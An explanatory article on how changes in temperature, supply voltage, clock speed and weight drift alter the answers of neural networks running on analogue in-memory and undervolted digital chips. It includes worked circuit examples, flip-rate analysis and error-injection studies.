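# How changes in temperature, voltage and other operating conditions affect neural networks in hardware, and how far their answers can be trusted

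## Neural networks in hardware and the conditions they run under

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as an image or a second of sound, into an answer, such as a label. Nearly all of that calculation is one operation, called multiply-accumulate, repeated millions or billions of times. It multiplies each input by a stored number, called a weight, and adds up the products. Training sets the weights, usually once and on large computers. Inference applies the trained network to new inputs and continues for as long as answers are needed. At scale, inference can take more than 90% of the total energy and cost, according to *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026).

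There is strong pressure to reduce the energy that inference uses. An ordinary processor wastes much of its energy moving weights between memory and the arithmetic circuits. Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) set out to remove this problem in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*. Designers can do the arithmetic inside the memory, using electric currents to represent numbers, or they can keep a conventional digital chip and run it at a lower voltage. Both choices make the answer depend more on the chip's temperature, supply voltage and clock speed. The same network with the same weights and input can then give different answers at different times, often with no error message.

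### Two ways to multiply and add

For an artificial neuron with inputs 2, 1 and 3 and weights 10, 20 and 5, the correct result is 2×10 + 1×20 + 3×5 = 55.

In an analogue array, each weight is stored as the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily the cell passes current. For example, three cells with conductances of 10, 20 and 5 microsiemens might receive inputs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 volts. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell is its voltage times its conductance, which gives 2, 2 and 1.5 microamperes. The cells share an output wire, where the currents add up to 5.5 microamperes, and a converter at the end of the wire turns this total into the digital number 55. All the cells in the column work at once, as do hundreds of columns beside it, in what is called in-memory computing. Some chips encode each input as the length of a pulse instead of its voltage, and add up electric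 charge instead of current.

A conductance cannot be negative, so designers store positive and negative weights in separate cells and subtract one current from the other. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026), a design study, states that the subtraction also cancels, to first order, any drift the paired cells share. This works when both conductances shift by the same amount, but not when they change by the same percentage. If both rise by 10%, their difference also rises by 10%.

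If the chip warms up until every conductance is 10% higher, the wire carries 6.05 microamperes and the converter reads 60 or 61 instead of 55. No component has failed, and 60 is as valid a reading as 55. Klein (2025) writes in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a Heidelberg doctoral thesis, that analogue computing lacks the "safety net" of discretization.

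A digital chip removes small disturbances at every step because it stores numbers as bits, and a slightly low voltage still counts as a 1. A common design for neural networks is the systolic array, a grid of small arithmetic units that pass data to their neighbours on each clock tick. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *CREATE*, model one in which each unit multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products into a 24-bit running total.

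At low voltage transistors switch more slowly, which can cause a timing error, in which a signal arrives after the clock edge at which the chip stores the result. In the example, the last addition is 40 + 15, or 101000 + 001111 in binary, and it needs a carry from the fourth bit from the right into the fifth. If that carry is late, the chip stores 100111, which is 39, instead of 110111, which is 55. The longest carry chains are the most likely to cause these errors, and they end in the bits that are worth most. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (2026) finds that the high-order bits of a 24-bit total fail first while the low bits stay correct. A late carry into the bit worth 2²⁰ makes the sum wrong by about a million.

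### The main kinds of hardware

The analogue chips that use the least energy run their transistors below threshold, at gate voltages too low to switch them fully on, and compute with the tiny current that still flows. Rizzo, Strangio and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature-Resilient Analog Neuromorphic Chip in Single-Polysilicon CMOS Technology*, cite energy savings of up to two orders of magnitude over digital accelerators. However, the subthreshold current varies exponentially with temperature. On their own chip, before any compensation, a rise of 30 °C could cause an error of more than 75% in a stored weight.

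The same chip also belongs to the flash family, which stores each weight as charge trapped on an isolated gate inside a transistor. Ordinary chip factories can make these cells, and the weights survive when the power goes off. But the charge leaks over days and weeks, and rewriting the weights is slow. Rizzo and colleagues need tens of rounds of pulses and checks to set theirs.

Phase-change memory stores a weight as the conductance of a tiny piece of material, which depends on how much of it is glassy and how much is crystalline. The IBM chip that Le Gallo and colleagues describe has 64 cores, each holding a 256 × 256 grid of weights. The chip's roughly 4.2 million weights stay in place while only the inputs move, and it reaches 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt. Resistive memory stores a weight in a thin conducting filament that voltage pulses grow or dissolve. Both kinds are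 dense and keep their contents without power, but their precision is limited. *Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) puts it typically below 6 bits, or fewer than 64 distinguishable levels, though that paper promotes a rival device. *ThRIve* (2026), which also covers a third type, ferroelectric memory, notes that the same temperature causes different weight errors in each type, so a result from one does not carry over to another.

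Mixed-signal neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells with analogue circuits and surround them with digital control. The most relevant example here is BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University. It was designed for networks that communicate in spikes, as the brain does, but it also performs ordinary multiply-accumulate operations. A 6-bit weight sets the strength of a current, a 5-bit input sets how long the current flows, and an 8-bit converter reads the accumulated charge. As before, the energy saving comes with low numerical precision and circuits whose behaviour shifts with temperature.

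Undervolting a digital accelerator, or running it below its nominal voltage, saves energy because power falls with the square of the voltage. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 volts cuts power by about a fifth. Xie and colleagues study undervolting for battery-powered robots. But lowering the voltage leaves less time to spare before each clock edge and makes bits in on-chip memory more likely to flip.

Energy figures for analogue arrays need careful interpretation because every column requires a converter. Ulmann and colleagues warn that conversion can use more energy and chip area than the analogue computation itself.

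### The operating point and what moves it

A chip's operating point is its temperature, supply and bias voltages, and clock frequency at a given moment. Bias voltages are internal reference voltages that set how analogue circuits behave. The operating envelope is the range of operating points for which the maker has specified or tested that the chip works.

The temperature of a chip outdoors changes with the weather, and the chip also heats itself. *Beyond Noise* (Summ, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the BrainScaleS-2 chip was at about 40 °C in the laboratory before it was heated with a heat gun. A chip tested "at room temperature" may therefore be hotter than the room.

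The voltage of a lithium-ion cell stays fairly steady until the cell is nearly empty and then drops steeply, and any burst of current lowers it further. Yuzawa and Tomizuka (2026), in *Mitigating Compiler Fusion-Induced Power Bursts in Mobile NPU Inference*, replaced a smartphone's battery with an adjustable supply and lowered the voltage in steps of about 10 millivolts while the phone ran image-recognition networks. With networks that had higher peak currents, the phone slowed its clock at a higher supply voltage, roughly 0.15 volts higher for each extra ampere. They treat this as an association, because the networks differed in other ways too. Still, it means that a network affects the voltage and clock speed at which it runs. Compiling one network differently reduced its peak current from 3.12 to 1.94 amperes.

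Voltage also varies in hardware that runs on mains power. When a data-centre processor goes from idle to full load, its current can change by 2,000 amperes per microsecond or more, according to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026). The wiring cannot deliver the extra current instantly, so the voltage dips. Recent rack specifications limit these swings to about ±3% in prescribed tests. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that the usual monitoring software samples far too slowly to detect them.

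Activity in a neighbouring chip can also cause a voltage dip. In *ReVolt*, Sharma, Kanani and colleagues (2026) model packages in which several small chips share one set of supply wires. A surge in one chip lowers the voltage at the others, so a chip's own activity is not enough to predict the total dip it will experience. A chip that passed its test alone may therefore run under conditions in the package that the test never produced.

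The age of the weights has effects similar to those of the operating point, although it is not part of it. In many analogue memories the stored values drift, or change gradually after they are written, even at constant temperature and voltage.

Two other sources of error are easy to confuse with these. One is manufacturing variation, which makes every analogue chip different from the start. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) measured these differences by running the same 4,078 test samples ten times on each of five chips, which separates variation between chips from variation between runs on the same chip. Ignoring a chip's imperfections during training can greatly reduce accuracy. Klein describes a spoken-keyword network that scored 80.8% in software and 12.3% on BrainScaleS-2. Engineers respond with hardware-in-the-loop training, in which the real chip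 computes the network's answers during training, or with noisy training, which adds random errors so that the network learns to tolerate them.

Manufacturing variation and the operating point interact. Rizzo and colleagues found that two cells set to the same weight at 30 °C can have different weights at another temperature, because each cell responds differently to heat.

The other source of errors is cosmic radiation. A particle strikes a memory cell or circuit and flips a bit, and a second run of the calculation normally comes out right. A bad operating point, however, lasts as long as the conditions that cause it and can shift many cells in the same direction at once, so repeating the calculation on the same chip a moment later may reproduce the error.

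### Noise, systematic error and failure

If repeated runs of the earlier neuron, whose correct result is 55, give 54, 56 and 55, the chip has noise, which is random error that differs each time. If they give 60, 62 and 61, there is also a systematic error of about 6, which is repeatable for that circuit at that operating point. Averaging several runs reduces only the noise, and a fixed correction reduces only the systematic error.

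One systematic change is a change in gain, the common factor by which all of a chip's outputs exceed or fall short of the exact results. Summ and colleagues compute gain as the median ratio of measured to exact outputs. They then subtract the exact outputs, scaled by the gain, from the measured ones. For each neuron, the mean of the remainder over 100 multiplications is the systematic error, and its standard deviation is the noise. Since they drew new random weights and inputs every time, the standard deviation probably also includes repeatable errors that depend on the particular numbers, so this method may overstate the true noise. A pure change of gain is fairly harmless in some networks because the largest output stays the largest, but it is no longer harmless when the enlarged signals reach the limit set by the supply voltage.

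Answers can also worsen gradually or fail suddenly. The analogue arrays that Sharma and colleagues study have two voltage limits. At the higher one, the converter begins to confuse neighbouring levels and the network's accuracy starts to fall. At the lower one, the circuit stops working. Between the two, the chip still delivers answers on time but is less often right, which is harder to notice than a complete failure. A digital chip gives exactly the same results down to the voltage at which the slowest signal in use misses its clock edge. Below that voltage, it can keep running while giving badly wrong results.

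The usual defence on analogue chips is calibration, in which engineers measure a chip's errors at one operating point and adjust its settings to cancel them. On the IBM chip, an initial calibration corrects offsets, gain and curvature in the converters. Le Gallo and colleagues stress that nobody has to repeat it for a different network, but this does not show whether the calibration holds at a different temperature.

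On digital chips the corresponding defence is the guardband, the margin between the voltage or clock speed a chip is set to and the one at which it starts to fail. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional allowance of 15% for ageing and 5% for random variation. With that allowance, a circuit whose slowest signal takes 0.8 nanoseconds would be given 0.96 nanoseconds per clock cycle, so its clock would run at 1.04 gigahertz instead of 1.25. Undervolting saves energy by lowering the supply voltage into this margin.

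When the margin runs out, engineers measure the resulting errors as a bit error rate, the fraction of stored or computed bits that are wrong. Even at an error rate of one in ten million, a network that computes a billion 24-bit sums per answer gets about 2,400 bits wrong each time. The harm depends on which bits they are.

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that no hardware or software check reports. Meta (2025) often traces such faults in its own data centres to defects in the silicon, and finds that they depend on voltage, frequency, temperature and the age of the device. Error-correcting codes protect stored bits well, but arithmetic is harder to protect. According to *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026), even running calculations twice does not eliminate silent errors. In an analogue array, an error is a current somewhat larger or smaller than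 it should be, so there are no wrong bits to check for.

### What a test at one operating point covers

Suppose a maker tests a network on a chip at 30 °C and full voltage, and it gets 900 of 1,000 images right. If the chip is digital and running inside its guardband, the result will be the same at any other operating point in the guardband, because the bits are identical. But it is hard to know where the guardband ends. Li and colleagues point out that timing errors depend on the inputs as well as the conditions, since different numbers send signals down different paths. A chip can therefore pass a test at low voltage because the test images never used the slowest path.

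An analogue chip may have no range of conditions over which its answers stay identical, and accuracy alone can hide the changes. Suppose a chip classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly at one temperature and 900 again at 60 °C. It may now get 60 images wrong that it used to get right, and 60 right that it used to get wrong, so at least 12% of its answers would have changed with no change in accuracy. The flip rate is the fraction of inputs whose predicted class changes between two operating points. Average accuracy is of little use to someone whose brakes or insulin dose depend on one of those inputs.

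Manufacturers test a network at one or a few operating points, but people use it at many others. How much can be inferred from the test about those other points, and what further evidence would justify relying on the network where a wrong answer causes harm?

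## What circuit theory predicts when conditions change

Engineers can partly predict by hand how changing conditions will affect a network's answers. They use formulas from device physics to work out how a transistor or memory cell responds to heat, voltage and time, then calculate how that response changes the network's output. The formulas predict the kind of error well but are much less reliable about its size, because each contains constants that have to be measured.

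### Heat and voltage below threshold

The current through a transistor depends on the voltage between two of its terminals, the gate and the source. Below threshold it follows

I ∝ exp((V_GS − V_th) / (m·kT/q)).

V_GS is the voltage between gate and source, and V_th is the threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on. kT/q is the temperature expressed as a voltage, about 26 millivolts at room temperature. The constant m is somewhat above 1 and depends on how the transistor is built.

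The threshold falls by about 1 millivolt per °C as the chip warms, according to Rizzo and colleagues. A rise of 30 °C therefore lowers it by about 30 millivolts. With m = 1.5, the denominator is 1.5 × 26 = 39 millivolts, so the current grows by a factor of exp(30/39), or about 2.2. The neuron whose correct sum is 55 would give about 119.

An error in the gate voltage changes the same exponent. If a bias circuit puts 10 millivolts too much on the gate, about 1% of a 0.9-volt supply, the current rises by a factor of exp(10/39), which is an increase of 29%.

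The estimate of 2.2 holds kT/q fixed at 26 millivolts, but kT/q is proportional to absolute temperature and grows by about 10% between 30 and 60 °C (303 and 333 kelvin). This changes the ratios between weights. A weight W(T0) written at temperature T0 becomes proportional to W(T0)^(T0/T) at temperature T, with both temperatures in kelvin. Over this range the exponent is 0.91, so a 10 to 1 ratio between two weights becomes 8.1 to 1. The small weight has grown 23% relative to the large one, so no single correction factor can correct both.

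Cells also differ in how fast their thresholds fall with temperature. If one cell's threshold falls by 1.0 millivolt per °C and its neighbour's by 1.1, the two thresholds move 3 millivolts apart over 30 °C, and currents that were equal at the start end up 8% apart. Rizzo and colleagues regard this scatter as unpredictable and therefore impossible to compensate. On their chip, though, the shared magnification has a larger effect than either the scatter or the bending of the ratios.

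### Heat and time in phase-change memory

Warming raises the conductance of the glassy part of a phase-change cell more than that of the crystalline part. Sarwat, Philip and colleagues (2021), in *Projected mushroom type phase-change memory*, model the resistance of each part as proportional to exp(E/kT), where E is an activation energy, roughly the energy a charge carrier needs before it can move. They measured 0.21 electronvolts for the glassy material and 0.08 for the crystalline. With those values, warming from 30 to 60 °C multiplies the glassy part's conductance by 2.1 and the crystalline part's by 1.3. Weights stored mainly in the glassy material therefore grow relative to the others, so here too a single correction factor cannot correct all the weights.

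Time has its own law. After a write, the glassy material slowly relaxes into a more stable structure and conducts less well. The conductance follows

G(t) = G(t0)·(t/t0)^(−ν),

where t0 is a reference time shortly after programming and ν is the drift exponent. Suppose ν = 0.05 and t0 = 20 seconds. A day is 4,320 times t0, and 4,320^(−0.05) = 0.66, so 66% of the conductance is left after a day. The loss slows down as time goes on, because each tenfold increase in elapsed time removes the same 11% of whatever remains. A cell that loses 34% of its conductance on the first day loses only another 17% of the original value over the rest of the year.

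The average loss is easy to correct. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023), a simulation study of phase-change chips, describes the usual procedure. Just after programming, the chip runs some known inputs and adds up the sizes of its outputs. Before later use it runs the same inputs again, and digital logic multiplies every output by the ratio of the old total to the new one. This corrects cells with the average drift exponent, which is 0.05 in the table, but overcorrects or undercorrects the others.

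| Drift exponent ν | Left after a day | After rescaling | Left after a year | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 78% | 18% too high | 65% | 33% too high |
| 0.05 | 66% | correct | 49% | correct |
| 0.07 | 56% | 15% too low | 37% | 25% too low |

On Le Gallo and colleagues' 64-core chip, the error keeps growing after rescaling because each weight drifts at a slightly different rate.

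Exponents of 0.03 and 0.07 are more common among small weights than large ones. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* uses a statistical fit to measurements on a large array. In that fit, the standard deviation of ν is 0.008 for cells at maximum conductance and about 0.023 for cells at a tenth of it, so an exponent 0.02 away from the mean is ordinary for a small weight but rare for a large one. Small weights also drift faster on average, with a mean ν of about 0.06, compared with 0.049 for the largest weights. Drift therefore shrinks small weights relative to large ones, which is the opposite of heat's effect in a subthreshold array.

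Rescaling the outputs by 1/0.66, or about 1.5, also amplifies by the same factor any noise that entered after the memory cells, for instance in the converter.

### Delay and bit errors on digital chips

On a digital chip the conditions act on time. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the standard approximation for the delay of a logic gate at supply voltage V:

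delay ∝ V / (V − V_th)^α,

where α is a constant of the transistor, typically between 1 and 2. The circuit works as long as the delay of every path fits within one clock period.

With V_th = 0.35 volts and α = 1.3, the expression comes to 1.96 at 0.9 volts and 2.26 at 0.8 volts, so the lower voltage slows every path by about 15%. If the slowest path takes 0.9 nanoseconds at 0.9 volts, it has 10% slack in a 1-nanosecond clock period. Its result starts arriving late at about 0.82 volts, and at 0.8 volts it takes 1.04 nanoseconds. The delay grows faster as the supply voltage nears the threshold, rising another 21% from 0.8 to 0.7 volts and 33% from 0.7 to 0.6.

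Heat speeds transistors up by lowering their threshold voltage, V_th, and slows them down by making the charge carriers less mobile. Near the nominal voltage, the loss of mobility usually has the larger effect, so a chip slows down as it heats up. Closer to the threshold, the drop in V_th can have the larger effect, and the chip then slows down as it cools. An undervolted chip that passes its test in a warm room may therefore fail in the cold, although tests at full voltage would lead its maker to expect failures in the heat.

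Stored bits fail for a different reason. Each cell of on-chip memory needs a certain minimum voltage to keep its bit, and manufacturing variation makes this minimum slightly different for every cell. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) attributes the growth of memory errors at low voltage to this variation. Suppose, as an invented example, that the minimum voltages of a million cells follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.50 volts and a standard deviation of 0.04. At 0.70 volts, the supply is five standard deviations above the mean and probably no cell fails. About 32 cells fail at 0.66 volts, 1,350 at 0.62 and 23,000 at 0.58. Each 0.04-volt drop multiplies the number of errors, so the growth is roughly exponential, although the multiplier shrinks as the voltage falls.

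Omidi and colleagues give a similar law for arithmetic faults, with a probability of about exp(−β(V − V_min)). The formula describes little more than the shape of the curve. The constant β depends on the hardware, and the formula gives a fault probability of 1 at V_min, even though they define V_min as the lowest stable voltage.

A cell that fails at one voltage will usually fail at every lower one too, and the pattern of bad cells is largely fixed for a given chip and voltage, so these errors are systematic. Ordinary error correction soon becomes inadequate as errors increase. Stutz and colleagues calculate that at a bit error rate of 1%, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more wrong bits, too many for the common codes to repair. As with late carries, errors in the high bits do the most damage. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes its value by 128 steps, half the range, compared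 with one step for the lowest bit.

### What a change of gain does to the answer

The biggest effect of heat and drift on an analogue array is a change of gain, which does no harm in the simplest networks. Most image networks pass the output of each layer through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If a gain change multiplies every weight in a layer by g, it also multiplies every sum and every ReLU output by g. In a network of L layers that only multiplies, adds and applies ReLU, the same change in every layer multiplies all the final scores by g^L, so the highest score stays the highest and the predicted class is the same.

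Even then, the network's confidence can change. Many networks turn their scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which depends on the differences between scores. If two classes score 4.0 and 3.0, softmax gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 73%. If the gain multiplies both final scores by 2.2, this rises to 90%, and at a factor of 0.66 it falls to 66%. The network picks the right class in all three cases, but a system that hands cases to a person when confidence is below 70% would hand over only the third.

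Circuits can also only handle a limited range of values. Suppose the converter can read sums up to 10 and two classes score 6 and 5. At a gain of 2.2 the sums should be 13.2 and 11, but the converter reports 10 for both, so the difference between the classes is lost. Designers leave little headroom because positive and negative contributions normally cancel. In the standard model of *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, an array has 512 rows, yet ten inputs at full strength on maximum weights are enough to saturate an output. A low supply voltage makes saturation more likely by lowering the limit.

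A gain below 1 makes the scores too small. If each of ten layers has a gain of 0.66, the final scores shrink to 0.66^10, or 1.6%, of their proper size. A score that used to span 100 steps of a converter now spans one or two, so rounding and noise determine how the scores rank.

Biases are a more general problem. A bias is a constant that the network adds to a neuron's sum, and nearly all networks have them. *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training* (2023), a guide to simulation software, writes the output of an analogue layer, leaving out the noise terms, as

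y_i = α_i · f(Σ_j w_ij x_j) + β_i,

where f is the converter, α_i a digital scaling factor and β_i the bias. Designers can store the bias in the array as an extra set of cells or add it afterwards in digital logic. A digital bias does not change when the array's gain changes, so the balance between the bias and the weighted sum shifts.

For example, one class might score 4.0g and another 2.6g + 1.0, where g is the gain and 1.0 is the second class's bias. At full gain, g = 1, they score 4.0 and 3.6, and the first class wins. At g = 0.66, the gain after a day of drift in the earlier example, they score 2.64 and 2.72, and the second class wins. The scores are equal at g = 1.0/1.4 = 0.71, which this array reaches in less than five hours. Every input has such a crossing point if the runner-up has the larger bias. As the gain falls, the answers therefore shift towards classes with large biases,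 and the chip gives some labels too often and others too rarely. The usual rescaling after drift corrects this if the digital logic applies it before adding the bias.

Putting the biases into the array is a full remedy only in a one-layer network, where everything scales by the gain g and the outputs keep their order. In a two-layer network, the input's contribution passes through two arrays and scales by g², while the second layer's bias passes through one and scales by g. This changes the balance between them, and the change grows with every added layer. In a deep network with a low gain, the last few biases outweigh the input image.

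Many image networks have another set of fixed constants. In batch normalisation, a layer subtracts the average of its signal and divides by its typical spread, using values calculated during training. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) found that the accuracy of their 32-layer network fell to chance within about 1,000 seconds when nothing corrected the drift. With their average exponent of about 0.06 and a first reading at 25 seconds, the cells would still have had about 80% of their conductance by then. But the loss recurs in every layer, and the stored averages no longer match the signal.

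### Independent and shared errors

Random errors that are independent from cell to cell mostly cancel when a column sums many products. For example, if a column sums 100 products, each from an input of 1, and every weight has an independent random error of about 0.1, the total error is typically 0.1 × √100 = 1. If all the weights share an error of +0.1, the total error is 10.

Semenova, Porte and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks*, analyze how noise passes through whole networks. Their main example has two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. They add noise that is either separate for each neuron or common to a whole layer, and they name supply voltage and temperature as typical sources of common noise. Each neuron averages over the 200 before it, which shrinks separate noise about 14-fold but does not reduce common noise.

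They also find that the first and last layers are the most sensitive. But each of those layers in their network is a single neuron, so its noise can't be averaged across neurons. The network's connections are also all positive and equal, so the signal adds up in full while the noise cancels. In a trained network, with positive and negative weights, much of the signal cancels too, so averaging helps less.

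In a classic analysis, *Sensitivity of feedforward neural networks to weight errors*, Stevenson, Winter and Widrow (1990) studied networks whose neurons output only +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the weighted sum. They derived an approximate probability that an output neuron is wrong, which rises with the percentage change in the weights and with the number of layers. The probability hardly depends on the number of weights per neuron or neurons per layer once these are about 100 or more, so making the layers wider still does not average the errors away.

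*Quantitative Failure Models of Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Dzwonczyk, 1991), an MIT thesis that builds on this work, describes the effect of weight changes geometrically. A neuron's weights form an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. A flat boundary at right angles to the arrow separates the inputs that give +1 from those that give −1. If a change in the weights turns the arrow, the boundary turns with it, and the neuron gives the wrong answer for inputs that lie between the old and new boundaries. If the inputs are evenly distributed in all directions, the fraction it gets wrong is θ/π, where θ is the angle of the turn in radians.

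Independent errors of 10% in the weights push the weight vector sideways by about a tenth of its length. This turns the vector by 5.7 degrees and puts 3.2% of inputs on the other side of the decision boundary. The number of weights doesn't affect these results, because the vector's length and the sideways push both grow with the square root of that number. If all the weights increase by 10% together, the vector gets longer but doesn't turn, so no input changes sides.

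Semenova and colleagues find that shared errors are the dangerous ones, while in this geometry a shared percentage error is harmless. The results differ because Semenova and colleagues measure how far the output values stray, whereas Stevenson and colleagues count wrong decisions. A change of gain shifts all the output values but, in a network without biases or saturation, doesn't change any decisions. If a network reports a quantity, such as a distance or a dose, a change of gain makes its answer wrong. For a classifier, the scatter between cells matters more once the chip has corrected its gain.

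A shared error can also add a fixed amount to every weight instead of changing each by a percentage. In the final layer, this raises all scores equally, so their order stays the same. In a hidden layer, it can switch on neurons that ReLU should have kept at zero, which changes the result. Designs that subtract one cell in each pair from the other remove most of this error.

The geometry also explains why errors grow with depth. A wrong output in one layer is a wrong input to the next, and Dzwonczyk treats a wrong input as a weight with its sign reversed. If every layer has independent weight errors of 10%, and wrong outputs occur independently of each other, about 3% of neurons give wrong outputs in the first layer, 12% in the second and 23% in the third.

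These figures are probably too pessimistic for present-day networks. The output of a neuron with only two output values can flip completely when its input changes slightly near zero, whereas a ReLU's output changes only slightly. Piché (1992), in *Robustness of feedforward neural networks*, extended the analysis to neurons with smooth responses and derived formulas for the variance of the output error. But that analysis assumes random weights and inputs, and training moves most inputs away from the boundaries.

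The effect of an error also depends on whether it grows with the weight. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021) tested four image networks and found that all of them tolerated errors proportional to the weight much better than errors of a fixed size. Most weights in a trained network are close to zero, so proportional errors barely change them. Fixed errors affect every cell, including the thousands that should contribute nothing, and they build up in large layers. One of the four networks, VGG-19, has a layer that adds 25,088 products for each output. Independent fixed errors in that layer add up to about 158 times the error of one cell, compared with 16 times in an array of 256 rows. The tolerance for proportional errors helps analogue chips a little, because most of the change that heat and drift cause in a conductance is proportional to it.

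### Score margin and flip rate

An input's margin is the difference between its highest and second-highest class scores. An error changes the answer only if it is large enough to close that margin.

Suppose that moving to a new operating point adds an independent random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference between two scores then has an error with a standard deviation of √2 × 0.2, or about 0.28. If an image's top two scores are 4.0 and 3.6, the margin is 0.4, and the probability that the errors reverse their order is about 8%. For a margin of 2.0, the probability is about one in a trillion. Nearly all the changed answers therefore come from inputs whose top two scores were already close.

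The flip rate is the average of these probabilities over all inputs. When the errors are small, it depends on only two numbers:

flip rate ≈ 0.56 · σ · ρ,

where ρ is the density of margins near zero, that is, the share of inputs per unit of margin. If 5% of inputs have margins below 1, evenly distributed, then ρ is 0.05 and a σ of 0.2 gives a flip rate of about 0.6%. Doubling the error doubles the flip rate, as does doubling the share of close calls. The formula covers independent errors only. A change of gain combined with fixed biases flips every input whose crossing point it passes, with no randomness involved.

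*Computation of Madalines' Sensitivity to Input and Weight Perturbations* defines the sensitivity of a network with +1 and −1 outputs as the probability, over all input patterns, that its output changes when its inputs and weights change. Alrab (1992), in *Sensitivity of Neural Networks to Random Change with Perturbed Weights and Biases*, studied margins in the data, using a test problem that groups patterns by their distance from the boundary between classes.

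Accuracy can change by at most the flip rate, and it changes by less when newly right and newly wrong answers offset each other. On a noisy chip, two runs at the same operating point will disagree on some inputs. A tester has to measure this background rate first, because only a flip rate above it is evidence that the new conditions had an effect.

A margin is useful only when measured relative to the error. Doubling all the weights in the last layer doubles every margin, but it also doubles the proportional errors, so the network is no safer. Stutz and colleagues apply this by capping the size of the weights during training. Training still requires large differences between scores, so the network has to produce them from many small weights instead of a few large ones, which makes it less sensitive to bit errors.

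### What the formulas leave open

Circuit theory does not give the values of the constants in its equations, and modest changes in them can reverse a prediction. In the delay example, an α of 1.3 gave a slowdown of 15% between 0.9 and 0.8 volts, which is too much for a circuit with 10% slack. The slowdown is only 9% if α is 1, so the circuit keeps working, but it is 33% if α is 2. All three values of α lie within the range that Omidi and colleagues call typical.

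Drift exponents vary even more. Sarwat and colleagues measured about 0.12 for the glassy state of their material and 0.028 for the crystalline state. With t0 at 20 seconds, the glassy state keeps 37% of its conductance after a day and the crystalline state keeps 79%. They also built cells with a thin conducting layer that carries most of the reading current past the glass, which cut the exponent about tenfold. In their model, however, the layer makes the exponent change with temperature, which it does not do in an ordinary cell. An engineer who measured the exponent of such a cell at one temperature would then get the drift wrong at another.

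Theory also cannot predict how far an individual cell departs from the average, because the equations contain a threshold, a drift exponent or a minimum voltage for each cell that has to be measured. Stutz and colleagues point out that the pattern of memory errors differs between chips and even between memory arrays on the same chip, so a full description needs a separate measurement for every array at every voltage. The average behaviour of a design is much easier to establish, but a single correction factor can remove the average shift.

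The density of close calls, ρ, depends on the network's training and the inputs it receives in use, not on the chip. A network for a car's camera may have few small margins on the clear photographs in its test set but many in fog. The same chip, at the same temperature and with the same errors in its weights, would then change many more answers on a foggy road than in the laboratory.

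## Simulations that inject errors into a network

Circuit formulas predict how far a current or a delay will shift, but not how many of a trained network's answers will change as a result. To find out, engineers run a software copy of the network and corrupt its numbers as it computes. This method, called error injection, usually needs no special chip, and it lets engineers test many conditions, switch each cause of error on and off separately, and repeat any run exactly. The results depend heavily on the error model, the rule for which numbers to corrupt and by how much.

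### How an error-injection study works

Engineers mainly use four error models:

- Gaussian noise adds to each weight a random number drawn from a bell curve. It is a quick stand-in for the errors of an analogue array.
- Independent random bit flips give every bit in a digital network a small chance of changing, whatever happens to the other bits.
- Gate-level timing simulation follows signals through every logic gate of a chip's design at a chosen voltage and records which bits arrive late.
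- A circuit model of an analogue array calculates the voltages and currents along its wires and through its cells.

After choosing a model, the engineer sets an error rate, injects errors at that rate and runs the test set. The effect on performance depends on which numbers the errors change, so the engineer repeats the run many times with new random errors and averages the results. Doing this at a range of error rates gives a curve of task performance against error rate.

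The last step converts error rates into operating conditions, using a separate curve that relates errors to voltage. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) describes this step for chips that slow down with age. Its method starts from an acceptable loss of accuracy, finds the highest bit error rate that causes no greater loss, and converts that rate into the longest delay the circuit may have. The supply voltage must then keep the delay below that limit.

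### Memory errors in a simulated drone

Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023), in *BERRY*, applied these steps to a simulated 27-gram Crazyflie drone that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Its network had 1.1 megabytes of weights and chose among 25 actions. The error model flipped random bits in the memory that held the weights and intermediate results. Each random pattern of bad bits represented one chip at one voltage. Wan and colleagues tried 500 patterns per setting and reported the average share of flights that succeeded.

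| Memory bits that are wrong | Success, ordinary training | Success, trained with bit errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.05% | 78.2% | 86.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

An error rate of 0.01% means about 900 wrong bits among the weights. At that rate, the ordinary network's average success rate fell by 4.4 percentage points, from 88.4% to 84.0%. The network could have flown slightly worse on every chip, or it could have flown normally on 95% of chips and failed every time on the other 5% (0.95 × 88.4 ≈ 84.0). The difference matters to an owner, who has only one chip.

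Wan and colleagues converted error rates to voltages using measurements from a 14-nanometre memory chip. They express voltage as a fraction of V_min, here the lowest voltage at which the memory made no errors. At 0.83 V_min about 0.00008% of bits are wrong, and at 0.77 V_min about 0.025%. This drop of 0.06 V_min multiplies the error rate by about 300, so a short voltage dip could raise the drone's error rate from harmless to damaging.

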